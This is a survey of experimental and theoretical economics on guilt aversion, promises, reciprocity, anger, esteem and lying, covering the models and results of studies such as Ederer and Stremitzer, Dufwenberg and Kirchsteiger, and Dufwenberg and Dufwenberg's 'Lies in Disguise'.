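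Suppose she has made a promise and can give any amount. Each dollar he receives costs her a third of a dollar, so she stops giving when he is 1/(3θ) dollars short of what she thinks he expects. If θ = 1/6, she stops 2 dollars short. She gives 5 dollars if she thinks he expects 7, and nothing if she thinks he expects 1. Without a promise, she gives nothing in either case.

Many people give money without promising anything, so Ederer and Stremitzer added altruism to the model before estimating θ, each person's sensitivity to guilt. They could do this for 104 people who had made choices both with and without a promise. Just under half had a θ of zero. About a quarter had a θ of around 20 or more, so high that they would fall less than 2 cents short of what they thought the other person expected. The remaining quarter were in between and gave up some money to reduce their guilt, but not enough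 to eliminate it.

These estimates probably overstate guilt because the model has no term for commitment. If someone gives more after a promise because she dislikes breaking her word, the model can classify her as guilt-averse.

Conditional guilt aversion can nevertheless explain several earlier results. Ellingsen and colleagues found that choices were unrelated to what the other player expected, but nobody in their experiments had made a promise. In Vanberg's experiment, dictators who got a new recipient had promised that recipient nothing. The theory can also explain why Vanberg's dictators shared more with their original partners, without assuming that people dislike breaking their word. Their promise may have made them care about an expectation they would otherwise have ignored.

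Contract law has a similar rule. Under the common-law doctrine of promissory estoppel, people who lose out by relying on an expectation can make a claim only if the other party's promise led them to rely on it.

The strict version of the theory, in which expectations have no effect without a promise, is hard to defend. Many people in Frankfurt and Lyon responded to expectations without having made a promise. Some people in Stockholm may have done the same, but others reacting in the opposite way could have hidden the effect.

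Ederer and Stremitzer's data don't support the strict version very well either. In a regression comparing choices made by the same person, the reliable device raised gifts by about 59 cents after a promise, 30 cents after a message without a promise, and 26 cents with no message. The last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but they are about half as large as the first. A promise may therefore strengthen guilt without being necessary for it.

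It's also possible that the promise itself makes no difference to guilt. The players chose whether to make one, and people who care about expectations may be more likely to do so. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that this could explain why expectations seemed to matter less without a promise.

### Changing both the promise and the expectation

*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied both factors. In Rome, 192 students played Vanberg's game but were told that the chance of switching partners was either 25% or 75%. A recipient should have less faith in a promise if the person who made it will probably not be his dictator. On a scale from 0 to 1, recipients who had received a promise put the chance of sharing at 0.74 when a switch was unlikely and 0.55 when it was likely. Dictators who had made a promise expected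 recipients to say 0.80 and 0.66.

Among dictators who had made a promise and kept their original recipient, 51% shared when the expectation was high and 58% when it was low. This is the opposite of what the expectation account predicts, though the difference could be due to chance.

The test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Los Angeles. The dictators' second-order beliefs in this comparison differed by 0.15, which is worth 1.5 tokens in a game with the same numbers as the hidden-action game. Scaled to that difference, the Los Angeles result implies an increase in sharing of just over 1 percentage point, which is far too small to detect in 286 decisions.

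*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) then used partner switching in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only player 2 can send a message and player 1 decides whether to trust her. Its participants were 226 students, again in Rome. The table combines the results of all three partner-switching experiments for people who had made a promise.

| Experiment | Shared with someone they had promised | Shared with someone another person had promised | Shared with someone nobody had promised |
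|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, two-way chat, 50% chance of a switch | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Rome, two-way chat, 25% chance | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Rome, two-way chat, 75% chance | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Rome, one-way message, 50% chance | 74% | 70% | 59% |

The expectation account predicts similar figures in the first two columns and a lower one in the third, which fits the second and fourth rows. The commitment account predicts a high figure only in the first column, which fits the first and third rows. Strict conditional guilt aversion makes the same prediction as the commitment account, so it does not easily explain the second and fourth rows, where people responded to an expectation that someone else's promise had created.

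Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the type of communication explains why the 2021 results differ from Vanberg's. In a two-way chat, either person might become the dictator, so the two can agree that whoever gets the role will share. People may feel bound by such an agreement regardless of expectations, and they may also want to repay a partner who would have shared with them. Neither motive applies in the same way to a one-way promise.

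This explanation is plausible, but the game, the messages and the city all changed between Vanberg's experiment and the 2021 one, so we can't tell which change mattered. It also doesn't explain why the two middle rows differ, since those participants had the same kind of chat. One relevant difference is that a promise raised recipients' expectations much more when a switch was unlikely (from 0.42 to 0.74) than when it was likely (from 0.41 to 0.55), so dictators with a new recipient had more reason to respond to someone else's promise when a switch was unlikely.

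Some of these comparisons involve few people. With a 25% chance of a switch, 47 dictators who had made a promise faced a recipient who had received a promise from someone else, and 21 faced a recipient who had received none. With a 75% chance, the evidence for commitment appeared only in the second half of the session.

### The kind of person who makes promises

In the 2021 experiment, some player 2s were given a new partner who had received someone else's promise. Among them, 70% of those who had made a promise themselves shared, compared with 31% of those who had not. Neither group had promised this partner anything, and they had fairly similar beliefs about what the partner expected. Much of the usual link between making a promise and sharing may therefore exist because people who choose to make promises are more likely to share anyway. In Vanberg's experiment, however, 54% of both groups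 shared in the same situation.

In both Rome experiments, only people who had made a promise shared more when a new partner had reason to expect more. In the 2021 experiment, they shared 70% of the time if someone had promised to share with the new partner, and 59% of the time if nobody had. People who had made no promise shared 31% and 39% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the earlier experiment, people who had made a promise shared 47% of the time when the new partner's expectations were high and 28% when they were low. People who had made no promise shared 29% and 27% of the time.

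One explanation is that people who care about others' expectations are also more willing to make promises. Another is that making a promise to anyone makes a person more sensitive to expectations in general. An experimenter could test these explanations by randomly choosing who can make a promise, then comparing how the two groups respond to expectations that someone else created.

### Promises that arrive late or not at all

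If people keep promises simply because they like to be consistent, they should keep a promise even if nobody receives it. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, tested this by varying whether promises reached the other player. Undelivered promises had no effect on behaviour, which is evidence against a purely private wish to match actions to words. The result is still compatible with people feeling committed to the person who receives the promise.

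In a second experiment, some promises arrived only after the other player had decided whether to trust. These late promises still had an effect, but a weaker one than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have persuaded the other player to trust, so people don't keep promises only to hold up their side of a bargain.

When a promise reaches its recipient, the person who made it may keep it because the recipient now expects them to, or because they feel bound by their word. Ederer and Stremitzer propose a more decisive experiment, in which some people make a promise and others don't, but the recipient expects nothing in either case. If the people who promised still gave more, guilt about disappointing the recipient could not be the reason.

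## Reciprocity and anger as responses to what others meant

Guilt aversion depends on what another person hoped to receive, not on how that person has behaved. But people also return favours and retaliate for slights, even when this leaves them worse off, and they usually care whether the other person meant to help or to hurt. Economists have modelled this mainly as reciprocity, in which people return kindness and unkindness, and as anger, in which they lash out after an unwelcome surprise.

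### Why kindness depends on beliefs

Suppose player 1 can either leave player 2 with 5 dollars or let her divide 10, in which case she can keep 9 and give him 1, or keep 1 and give him 9. Whether it is kind to let her choose depends on what he expects her to do. If he expects her to keep the 9, he is being generous. If he is counting on her to give him the 9, he is being unkind, because he expects her to end up with 1 dollar when she could have had 5. And if he had no alternative to letting her choose, he was neither kind nor unkind.

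Rabin built his 1993 model on this idea, but only for players who choose at the same time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended it to games where players move in turn. They measure a player's kindness by comparing two amounts. One is the payoff he expects the other player to get, given his choice. The other is the average of the highest and lowest payoffs he thinks he could have given her. (They see no deep reason for using the average, but it is simple.) A player's utility is then

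own payoff + θ × own kindness × the other player's kindness,

where θ is now sensitivity to reciprocity. The product is positive if both players are kind or both are unkind, so a reciprocal player gains by treating others as they treat her.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg use the example above to show how this works. Let p be the probability that player 1 gives to player 2 taking the 9. If he lets her choose, he expects her to get 9p + (1 − p) = 8p + 1. The average of this and 5 is 4p + 3, so his kindness is 4p − 2. She can leave him with 1 or 9, which average 5, so her kindness is −4 if she takes and 4 if she gives. Taking is worth 9 − 4θ(4p − 2) to her and giving is worth 1 + 4θ(4p − 2). She therefore gives if

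θ(4p − 2) > 1.

The table shows her utility when θ = 1.

| Player 1's estimate that she will take (p) | His kindness | Utility from taking | Utility from giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 17 | −7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

When θ is above 0.5, she wants to do the opposite of whatever he is sure she will do, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, as in the flowers example. In equilibrium she must be indifferent between taking and giving, which for θ = 1 requires p = 3/4. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret such probabilities as frequencies in a population, so three quarters of the people in her position would take.

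Greater sensitivity to reciprocity makes her give more often, but only up to a point. The equilibrium p is 0.625 when θ = 2 and never falls below one half, however high θ is. If most people in her position gave, letting them choose would no longer be kind, so they would have no kindness to repay.

The value of θ in this model depends on the unit of money, because the formula adds an amount of money to a product of two amounts. A θ of 1 in dollars is the same as a θ of 0.01 in cents. This makes estimates hard to compare across experiments, and they can't be compared with guilt sensitivities at all.

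### Judging kindness again after each move

Timing matters because people learn about each other's intentions as they play. Suppose player 2 in a prisoner's dilemma sees player 1's move before making her own. If both cooperate, each gets 6, and if both defect, each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other player gets 0.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger show that in a game like this, Rabin's theory allows an equilibrium in which player 2 would cooperate even after player 1 had defected. Player 1 cooperates in this equilibrium, so player 2 never has to carry out that implausible part of her plan. Their own theory rules this out by requiring players to reassess each other's kindness after every move and then choose optimally. If player 1 defects, he has been unkind whatever he expected player 2 to do, so she defects too.

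If he cooperates, then with these payoffs she cooperates if θ is above 1/6, defects if it is below 1/9, and randomizes in between. If both players are sensitive enough to reciprocity, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 defects because he thinks she plans to be unkind, and she then defects because he was unkind.

This game is a simple model of a firm that chooses a generous or a stingy wage and a worker who then chooses how hard to work. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger mention interviews by the economist Truman Bewley in which managers said they didn't cut pay in recessions because they worried about morale and thought workers would put in less effort.

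### Which alternatives should count?

A person's kindness depends on what else they could have done, so the theory needs a rule for which alternatives to include. For example, in the ultimatum minigame, player 1 can make a fair offer, which gives each player 5, or a greedy one. If the offer is greedy, player 2 can accept, which gives him 9 and her 1, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. If he is sure she will accept, he expects a greedy offer to give her 1, when he could have given her 5. The average of those two payoffs is 3, so his kindness is 1 − 3 = −2.

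Now suppose he could also set off a bomb that costs each of them 100. The lowest payoff he could give her is now −100, the average falls to −47.5, and the greedy offer has a kindness of 48.5. This is absurd, because choosing not to set off the bomb isn't generous.

Rabin, like Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, therefore ignores wasteful options when working out the lowest payoff, but they define waste differently. For Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, an option is wasteful if some alternative is at least as good for everyone whatever the other players do, and better for someone in at least one case. Rabin compares the options given only what player 1 believes player 2 will choose.

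The difference matters in the original trust minigame (5 each without trust, 10 each if player 2 shares, and 0 and 14 if she grabs). If player 1 is sure that player 2 will share, the safe payoff is worse for both, so Rabin's definition excludes it. Trusting her is the only option left, which makes it neither kind nor unkind. She has no kindness to repay, so she grabs, and mutual trust can't be an equilibrium.

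Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, call this the Paradox of Trust. They accept that people repay kindness, but they think trust usually depends on reciprocal cooperation, a willingness to play one's part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others play theirs. They have a point, since a player 1 who gives up 5 dollars because he is sure of getting 10 is hardly making a sacrifice.

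Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition avoids the paradox in this game. The safe payoff is better for player 1 if player 2 would grab, so choosing it isn't wasteful. Trusting her therefore has a kindness of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, even if he is sure she will share. But Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in this definition too. In *Modelling Kindness* (2018), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger concede the flaw and propose a slight revision.

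Intentions alone may not be enough to explain reciprocity. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger leave out concern for how equal the final payoffs are, though they think people probably care about this too. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, include both motives in their model, partly because of a questionnaire that asked people how kind various offers were.

### Guilt and reciprocity predict opposite responses

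In the trust minigame, guilt makes player 2 more willing to share when player 1 expects her to. Reciprocity has the opposite effect. Let q be the probability he gives to sharing. If he trusts her, he expects her to get 14 − 4q, compared with 5 from the safe payoff, so his kindness is 4.5 − 2q. The more confident he is that she will share, the less he thinks he is giving her. A reciprocal player 2 shares if

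10θ(4.5 − 2q) > 4.

The table compares a player 2 motivated only by guilt (sensitivity 0.5) with one motivated only by reciprocity (sensitivity 0.12).

| Chance of sharing, in player 1's view | What he expects to get | Guilt-averse player 2 | Kindness of trusting her | Reciprocal player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Grabs | 4.5 | Shares |
| 50% | 5 | Grabs | 3.5 | Shares |
| 75% | 7.5 | Grabs | 3.0 | Grabs |
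| 100% | 10 | Shares | 2.5 | Grabs |

The table leaves out people whose behaviour doesn't depend on expectations. A player 2 with a reciprocity sensitivity above 0.16 always shares, and one with a sensitivity below about 0.09 always grabs.

Promises should therefore weaken reciprocity. If player 2 promises to share and player 1 believes her, q rises and his trust becomes less kind. In most experiments, people who make promises share more, so this kind of reciprocity can't be the main reason people keep their word.

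Reciprocal people, like people who enjoy exceeding expectations, could offset guilt-averse people and help explain the weak average response in experiments like the one in Stockholm.

### Looking for two groups that cancel out

In *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal* (2016; journal version 2018), Engler, Kerschbamer and Page tested this explanation with 180 students in Australia. Players 1 and 2 started with 10 Australian dollars each. Player 1 could keep his money or send 3 dollars, in which case player 2 received 15. A random draw then either ended the game, leaving player 2 with all her money, or let her return any whole number of dollars up to 15. The chance that the game continued was 50%, 70% or 90%, and each of the 70 player 2s decided how much she would return at each probability.

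When the game is more likely to continue, player 1 should expect more money back on average. Guilt-averse players should then return more and reciprocal players less. To check these expectations, Engler and colleagues paid 40 observers to guess how much people would return. Allowing for the chance that the game ended early, their guesses came to $1.86, $2.78 and $3.67. The share of player 1s who sent money also rose, from about half to 74% and then 80%.

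Yet player 2 returned about the same amount each time: $3.30, $3.60 and $3.60 on average. Engler and colleagues then looked for different types of people. They set aside the 27% who returned almost nothing and used a statistical model to sort the others into three types. It classified 46% as guilt-averse, 27% as reciprocal and 29% as returning a fixed amount. (The estimates don't add up to exactly 100%.)

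The responses were tiny, even though these shares make both motives look common. As the chance of continuing rose from 50% to 90%, the guilt-averse type returned only about 28 cents more, and the reciprocal type about 96 cents less. A second analysis found no clear evidence that people differed in how they responded. Engler and colleagues concluded that a mixture of types probably doesn't explain the weak results in earlier experiments, and that neither theory may describe people's reactions very well.

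However, their design changed only one kind of expectation. Dividing the observers' figures by the chance of continuing gives the amount they expected player 2 to return if she got the opportunity, which was $3.72, $3.97 and $4.08 in the three cases. If people care about what others expect them to do when they are able to act, their situation was nearly the same each time. Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment with random devices had the same ambiguity, and participants who hadn't made a promise also responded only slightly.

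Simple guilt has a further problem in this game. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will return 10 dollars if she can, and the chance of continuing is 90%. On average, he expects 9 dollars, so she can return 9 without guilt. If he realizes this, he expects only 8.10 on average, so she can return 8.10, and so on down to zero. Engler and colleagues prove that guilt-averse players who reason this way return nothing, however strong their guilt. They find this counterintuitive and suspect it goes against the spirit of the theory. The result is another reason to think that people measure their obligations by what others expect them to do when they can act, rather than by an average that includes the cases where they can't.

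### Showing people the other player's preferences

In most experiments, people know nothing about their partner's preferences. *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. In it, 320 students at Bocconi University in Milan played a trust minigame. If player 1 didn't trust player 2, each got 1 euro. If player 1 did, player 2 could either share, which gave them 2 euros each, or grab, which gave player 1 nothing and player 2 4 euros.

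People in player 2's role also filled in a form. They had to imagine they had grabbed the 4 euros and could give some back. The form had 11 lines, one for each estimate player 1 might have made of the chance of sharing, from 0% to 100%. Guilt should make repayments rise as the estimate rises, and reciprocity should make them fall.

Attanasi and colleagues used the answers to estimate each person's sensitivity to both motives. Among the 160 people in player 2's role:

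- Guilt was the stronger motive for 55%.
- Reciprocity was stronger for 16%.
- Reciprocity was stronger at low expectations and guilt at high ones for 5%.
- The remaining 24% had estimated repayments that didn't depend on expectations. Most of these people would have repaid nothing.

In half of the pairs, player 1 then saw player 2's form before they played the trust minigame. If player 1 knows that player 2 is prone to guilt, player 1 should trust her, and she should share because she knows that player 1 expects it. The table covers the pairs for which the form gave a clear prediction. Everyone chose without knowing the other player's move, so the table also shows what player 2 would have done if player 1 had trusted her.

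| | Trust and sharing | Trust and grabbing | No trust, would have shared | No trust, would have grabbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the form | 11% | 24% | 18% | 47% |
| After seeing the form | 25% | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Second game in the groups without disclosure | 2% | 15% | 19% | 64% |

Trust and sharing were correlated only when player 1 had seen the form. He was then 50 percentage points more likely to trust player 2 if her answers implied strong guilt, and players 2 who gave such answers were 46 points more likely to share than the others. The model correctly predicted both players' choices in 58% of these pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted sharing only by players with a high estimated sensitivity to guilt, since reciprocity alone was never strong enough to make them share.

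The results are good evidence that the answers help predict how people will behave, but guilt may not explain all of this link. The form asked people what they would do after grabbing, and some may have wanted to make amends for this imaginary offence. Attanasi and colleagues included a term for such feelings in their estimates.

A bigger concern is that showing someone's answers to her partner works a bit like delivering a promise. A person who has written that she would give money back may not want to contradict herself in front of someone who has read it. When people filled in the form, they didn't know that the reader would be their next partner, so they had little reason to give a false impression. But they knew by the time they chose whether to share, so the experiment can't separate guilt about disappointing the partner from a wish to be consistent.

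### Do people's choices fit their own beliefs?

Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory without estimating anyone's θ. They asked people for their first- and second-order beliefs and worked out which choice would bring each person the most money and which would best repay the other player's kindness or unkindness. If the same choice does both, a person who follows the theory must make it, whatever their θ. Otherwise, either choice is compatible with the theory.

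In Antwerp, 132 students played the sequential prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs in euros. In Leuven, 172 played an ultimatum minigame where an equal offer gave 5 to each player and an unequal offer gave 7 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. In each game, about 80% of player 1s and all player 2s made choices that fitted the theory.

The test is easy to pass. A purely selfish player always passes, and many people had beliefs under which either choice would pass. If every player 1 had tossed a coin, about 60% would have passed in Antwerp and 72% in Leuven. In fact 79% and 78% passed, so the theory did noticeably better than chance in Antwerp but only slightly better in Leuven. Nearly all the player 1s who failed were kinder than the theory predicts. In Antwerp, for example, 12 people cooperated although their beliefs implied that defecting would pay more and that player 2 was unkind.

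Player 2's choices in Antwerp are more informative. Whatever player 1 has done, cooperating costs her 2 euros and gives him 6 more. Ten of 27 people cooperated after player 1 had cooperated, but none of 39 did after he had defected. Someone who likes helping others unconditionally would treat both cases alike, so unconditional altruism isn't a good explanation.

But inequity aversion explains the pattern just as well. If player 1 has cooperated, cooperating makes the payoffs equal, at 6 each. If he has defected, cooperating leaves player 2 with nothing while player 1 gets 8. To show that intentions matter, an experimenter would have to change what player 1 expected, or whether he had a choice, while keeping the payoffs the same. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe the evidence from earlier experiments as mixed. One found that only the final distribution mattered, while several found that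 both distribution and intentions mattered, especially when people responded to unkindness.

### Frustration and three kinds of anger

Anger can also make people hurt others at their own expense, but it has a different trigger. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, base their model on an old idea in psychology, that people who are frustrated become aggressive. They define a player's frustration at any point in a game as

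max(payoff expected at the start − best payoff she can still expect, 0).

Suppose player 1 in an ultimatum minigame can offer a fair split of 5 each or a greedy split that gives him 9 and player 2 only 1. Player 2 thinks there is an 80% chance of the fair offer and plans to accept either one, so she expects 0.8·5 + 0.2·1 = 4.20. If player 1 makes the greedy offer, the most she can get is 1, so her frustration is 4.20 − 1 = 3.20.

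Frustration resembles disappointment, but it depends on the best payoff a player can still get rather than the one she actually gets. Battigalli and colleagues explain why this matters with a game in which player 1 can either end play, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, or continue and let her choose between 2 for each of them and an outcome that leaves her with nothing. Suppose she expected him to end the game but planned to choose the bad outcome if he didn't. If disappointment caused aggression, the disappointment from carrying out this plan would be her reason for hurting him. But she isn't frustrated, because she can still get 2, so she takes it.

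A frustrated player also needs someone to blame. Battigalli and colleagues offer three ways to assign blame and illustrate them with a player called Penny, who can punish Abe, Ben or Don after a bad outcome. Don is the easiest to punish and Abe the hardest, but Don had no choice to make. Ben could have prevented the outcome, but only by correctly guessing the result of a chance move.

- **Simple anger.** Penny blames everyone, whatever they did. She punishes Don because she can hurt him most cheaply.
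- **Anger from blaming behaviour.** She blames people who could have prevented her frustration by acting differently. Don is innocent, so she punishes Ben.
- **Anger from blaming intentions.** She blames people only if she thinks they meant to frustrate her. Ben couldn't have known what would happen, so she punishes Abe.

Some psychologists think that frustrated people do lash out like this, even though punishing Don seems irrational. Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that the way people assign blame may depend on how tired they are or how much beer they have drunk.

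In all three versions, frustration changes what a player wants to do but isn't itself unpleasant, so she won't avoid a situation just because it would make her angry. The guilt formulas work the opposite way. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge that real frustration may be as unpleasant as disappointment.

### Anger and reciprocity in the ultimatum minigame

Both theories can explain why people reject greedy offers, but they depend on different beliefs. In the simplest version of the anger theory, each dollar that player 1 gets lowers a frustrated player 2's utility by θ times her frustration, F. Accepting a greedy offer is then worth 1 − 9·θ·F to her and rejecting it is worth 0, so she rejects it if 9·θ·F is above 1.

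Suppose θ = 0.05, so she rejects a greedy offer if her frustration is above about 2.2. If she thought there was an 80% chance of a fair offer, she rejects the greedy one, because her frustration is 3.2 if she had planned to accept it and 3 if she had planned to reject it. If she thought the chance was only 40%, she expected less to begin with, so her frustration is at most 1.6 and she accepts.

For a reciprocal player, her own forecast of the offer doesn't matter. If p is now the chance of rejection in player 1's view, his kindness when he makes a greedy offer is −2 − p/2. Rejecting costs her 1 and takes 9 away from him, so she rejects if

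9θ(2 + p/2) > 1.

A greedy offer is unkind whether or not she saw it coming.

The theories also differ on what player 1 may do. With reciprocity, he may make a greedy offer even if he is sure that player 2 will reject it. If he thinks she expects greed and plans to leave him with nothing, he sees her as unkind and wants to hurt her in return. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this a "street fight". Anger can't produce it because nobody is frustrated before the game starts, so player 1 makes whichever offer he expects to earn him more.

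### Evidence on anger

In *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum game*, Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) studied the theory in an experiment with this game. Such an experiment can't distinguish between simple anger and anger from blaming behaviour, because both make the same predictions when one player moves first and the other responds (Battigalli, 2021). Player 1 is the only other person involved, and he could always have made a better offer. Testing whether people blame bystanders requires a third player, like Don.

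Dhaene and Bouckaert's results from Leuven give a rough idea of how much frustration an ordinary ultimatum experiment creates. Only 4 of 44 people rejected the unequal offer of 3 euros. On average, people in player 2's role had put the chance of an equal offer at 33%, so they expected about 3.66 euros, and an unequal offer left them with a frustration of at most 0.66. Someone with that much frustration would need a θ of about 0.65, 13 times the value in the example above, to give up 3 euros in order to take 7 from player 1.

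The low rejection rate is therefore what the anger model would predict for people who weren't very surprised. But we would also expect it if most of them just wanted the money, so it isn't much of a test of the model. The player 1s overestimated how often people would punish them, thinking 34% of unequal offers would fail when only 9% did.

In Battigalli and colleagues' model, anger changes what players want but not how well they work out how to get it. Anger may also affect how well real people think. Proto and Castagnetti, in *Anger and Strategic Behavior*, made some participants angry before they played a "beauty contest" game. In the usual version, everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to a certain fraction of the average wins, so players have to work out how far ahead others are thinking. The angry participants chose numbers further from the equilibrium.

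## Esteem and the wish to be well thought of

Guilt depends on what another person expected beforehand, while esteem depends on what an onlooker concludes afterwards. Suppose taxi passengers leave their tips in a locked box, and the driver opens it in the evening without knowing who left what. A passenger with simple guilt tips as much as she would by hand, because a smaller tip would still leave the driver with less than he expected. A passenger who only wants the driver to think well of her leaves nothing. But she might tip generously by hand in front of a colleague, even one who had no expectations about the tip.

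Economists call the wish to be well thought of an image concern. A player can win or lose esteem only through what the onlooker knows at the end of the game, so predictions depend heavily on this terminal information.

### Opinions of acts and opinions of character

An onlooker may judge what a player did or what sort of person she is, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a formula for each. If she cares about opinions of her acts, her utility could be

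π + θ·(g − b),

where π is her material payoff, g is the onlooker's final estimate of the probability that she behaved well, and b is his estimate of the probability that she behaved badly. In the trust minigame, let sharing count as good and grabbing as bad. If the onlooker sees her choice, sharing is worth 10 + θ to player 2 and grabbing is worth 14 − θ, so she shares if θ is above 2. If he learns only that player 1 trusted her, his opinion is the same whatever she does, and she grabs however high θ is.

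The formula for character needs two more ingredients, because people have to differ in some trait that the onlooker can't see. Let v be how much a player truly cares about doing the right thing. Her utility is then

π + v·d + r·(the onlooker's final estimate of v),

where d is 1 for a good deed and −1 for a bad one, and r is how much she cares about her reputation.

Suppose that half of all player 2s have v = 3, the other half have v = 0, r is 2 for everyone, and the onlooker sees what each of them does. Those with v = 3 share anyway. Those with v = 0 give up 4 by sharing, so they share only if it brings them at least 4 in reputation. If none of them shared, the onlooker would assume that anyone who shares has v = 3. Sharing would then bring 2·3 = 6 in reputation, so they would want to share. If they all shared, the onlooker would estimate the v of someone who shares at only 1.5. Sharing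 would then bring only 3, so they would rather grab. In equilibrium, half of those with v = 0 share. Two thirds of the people who share then care about doing right, so the onlooker's estimate is 2 and sharing brings exactly the 4 in reputation that makes up for what they give up.

A good deed therefore improves a person's reputation less when selfish people do it too. The formula for acts does not depend on why she shared.

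Concern for one's reputation can also be wasteful. Battigalli and Dufwenberg mention a model by Hupkau and Maniquet in which capable people turn down a useful service because onlookers might mistake them for the less capable people who also use it.

### Why everyone might wear the same colour

Bernheim's (1994) model of conformity is about opinions of people's tastes. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's simplified version, each person has a favourite brightness of clothing, t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The fashionable taste is 1. Each person chooses a colour c, which everyone can see, and has the utility

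−(t − c)² − (1 − t_c)²,

where t_c is the average taste that observers attribute to people who wear c. The first part is the discomfort of wearing the wrong colour, and the second is the loss of status from seeming to have unfashionable taste.

In one equilibrium, everyone wears 1. Observers learn nothing from this colour, so they assume its wearers have the average taste, 1, and the wearers lose no status. Observers would assume that anyone in another colour had an extreme taste, either 0 or 2. A man whose favourite colour is 1.8 loses 0.8² = 0.64 by conforming, but he would lose 1 in status by wearing 1.8, so he conforms. Even people with the most extreme tastes lose no more by conforming than by wearing what they like.

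This equilibrium relies on observers judging harshly anyone who departs from the standard. If they assumed that everyone chose the colour he liked best, the same man would compromise on 1.4 and lose only 0.16 in comfort and 0.16 in status. People must also care enough about status. If its weight were a quarter as large, a person who departed from the standard would lose at most 0.25 in status, and anyone whose taste was more than 0.5 away from the standard would depart from it.

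Now suppose that everyone's true taste becomes public afterwards. Clothes can no longer change anyone's opinion, so people wear their favourite colours.

### Lying about a die roll

Researchers have tested image concerns most thoroughly with a lying game that Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) introduced and published in 2013. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives money in proportion to the report, except that a six pays nothing. The experimenters can't tell whether any one participant lied, but they can detect lying across the group because each number should come up about a sixth of the time.

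About 35% of people reported a 5, the most profitable number, and about 25% reported a 4. The excess of fours is puzzling because someone willing to lie could earn more by reporting a 5, and nobody could prove the lie.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise*, which a journal published in 2018, explain this with a concern for opinions of one's acts. Let x be the roll, with a six counting as 0, and let y be the report. An audience sees y but not x. The player's utility is

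y − θ × (the average amount of cheating that the audience infers from y).

Cheating is y − x if the report y is higher than the roll x, and zero otherwise. Utility doesn't depend on the roll, so an honest person who reports a 5 suffers as much from suspicion as a liar who reports a 5.

Full honesty can't be an equilibrium for any θ. If the audience expected everyone to be honest, it would infer no cheating from any report, so a player could report a 5 whatever the roll and get a utility of 5.

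It is also not an equilibrium for everyone to report a 5 if θ is above 2. The audience would learn nothing from the report, so it would infer average cheating of (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 2.5. A player's utility would be 5 − 2.5·θ, which is negative when θ is above 2. Players would switch to reporting 0, which always gives a utility of 0 because nobody can cheat by reporting the lowest number.

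Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg therefore look for an equilibrium in which people sometimes make each possible report. Every report must then give the same payoff, which is 0 because reporting 0 gives 0. The cheating inferred from a report of y must therefore be y/θ, so larger reports arouse more suspicion. In the equilibrium they find most plausible, nobody reports less than they rolled, and people who rolled any number below a given report are equally likely to make it. The table shows the result when θ = 3, calculated from their formula.

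| Report | Share of all reports | Share of these reports that are lies | Average cheating the audience infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 56% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 53% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 17.9% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0% | 0 |

A player who rolled a 2, for instance, reports a 5 a quarter of the time, a 4 about 21% of the time and a 3 about 18% of the time, and otherwise tells the truth. Everyone has the same θ, yet the population appears to contain honest people, partial liars and complete liars. So the experiment alone can't show that there are three types of people.

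The model's predictions for fives and fours are close to the data, but its prediction for zeros is less accurate. Based on Fischbacher and Heusi's experiment, an estimated 39% of people were honest. If only honest people report zeros, about 6.5% of reports were zeros, more than three times the share in the table. The model also has many other equilibria, so matching one pattern of reports is only limited evidence for it. For any θ of at least 1, for example, everyone might report 0 because the audience would assume that anyone who reported more had rolled a 0. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg support this unlikely-sounding possibility by citing an experiment by Utikal and Fischbacher in which nuns seemed to lie downwards, with none of them reporting either of the two most profitable numbers.

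### A direct cost of lying

An alternative explanation is that people dislike lying itself. Suppose a player loses θ for each unit by which he cheats, whatever anyone thinks. He then reports a 5 if θ is below 1 and tells the truth if θ is above 1, so he never tells a partial lie.

A player might tell partial lies if the disutility of lying rises faster than the size of the lie. In an example from Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, this disutility is 2/9 times the square of the money he gains by cheating, so he exaggerates by 2 points when each point is worth 1 dollar but by only 1 point when each is worth 2 dollars. But when the experimenters tripled the payoffs in the original experiment, behaviour did not change noticeably. The image model predicts this because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves its equilibria unchanged. Kajackaite and Gneezy did find an effect of incentives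 in a different design, so this evidence isn't decisive.

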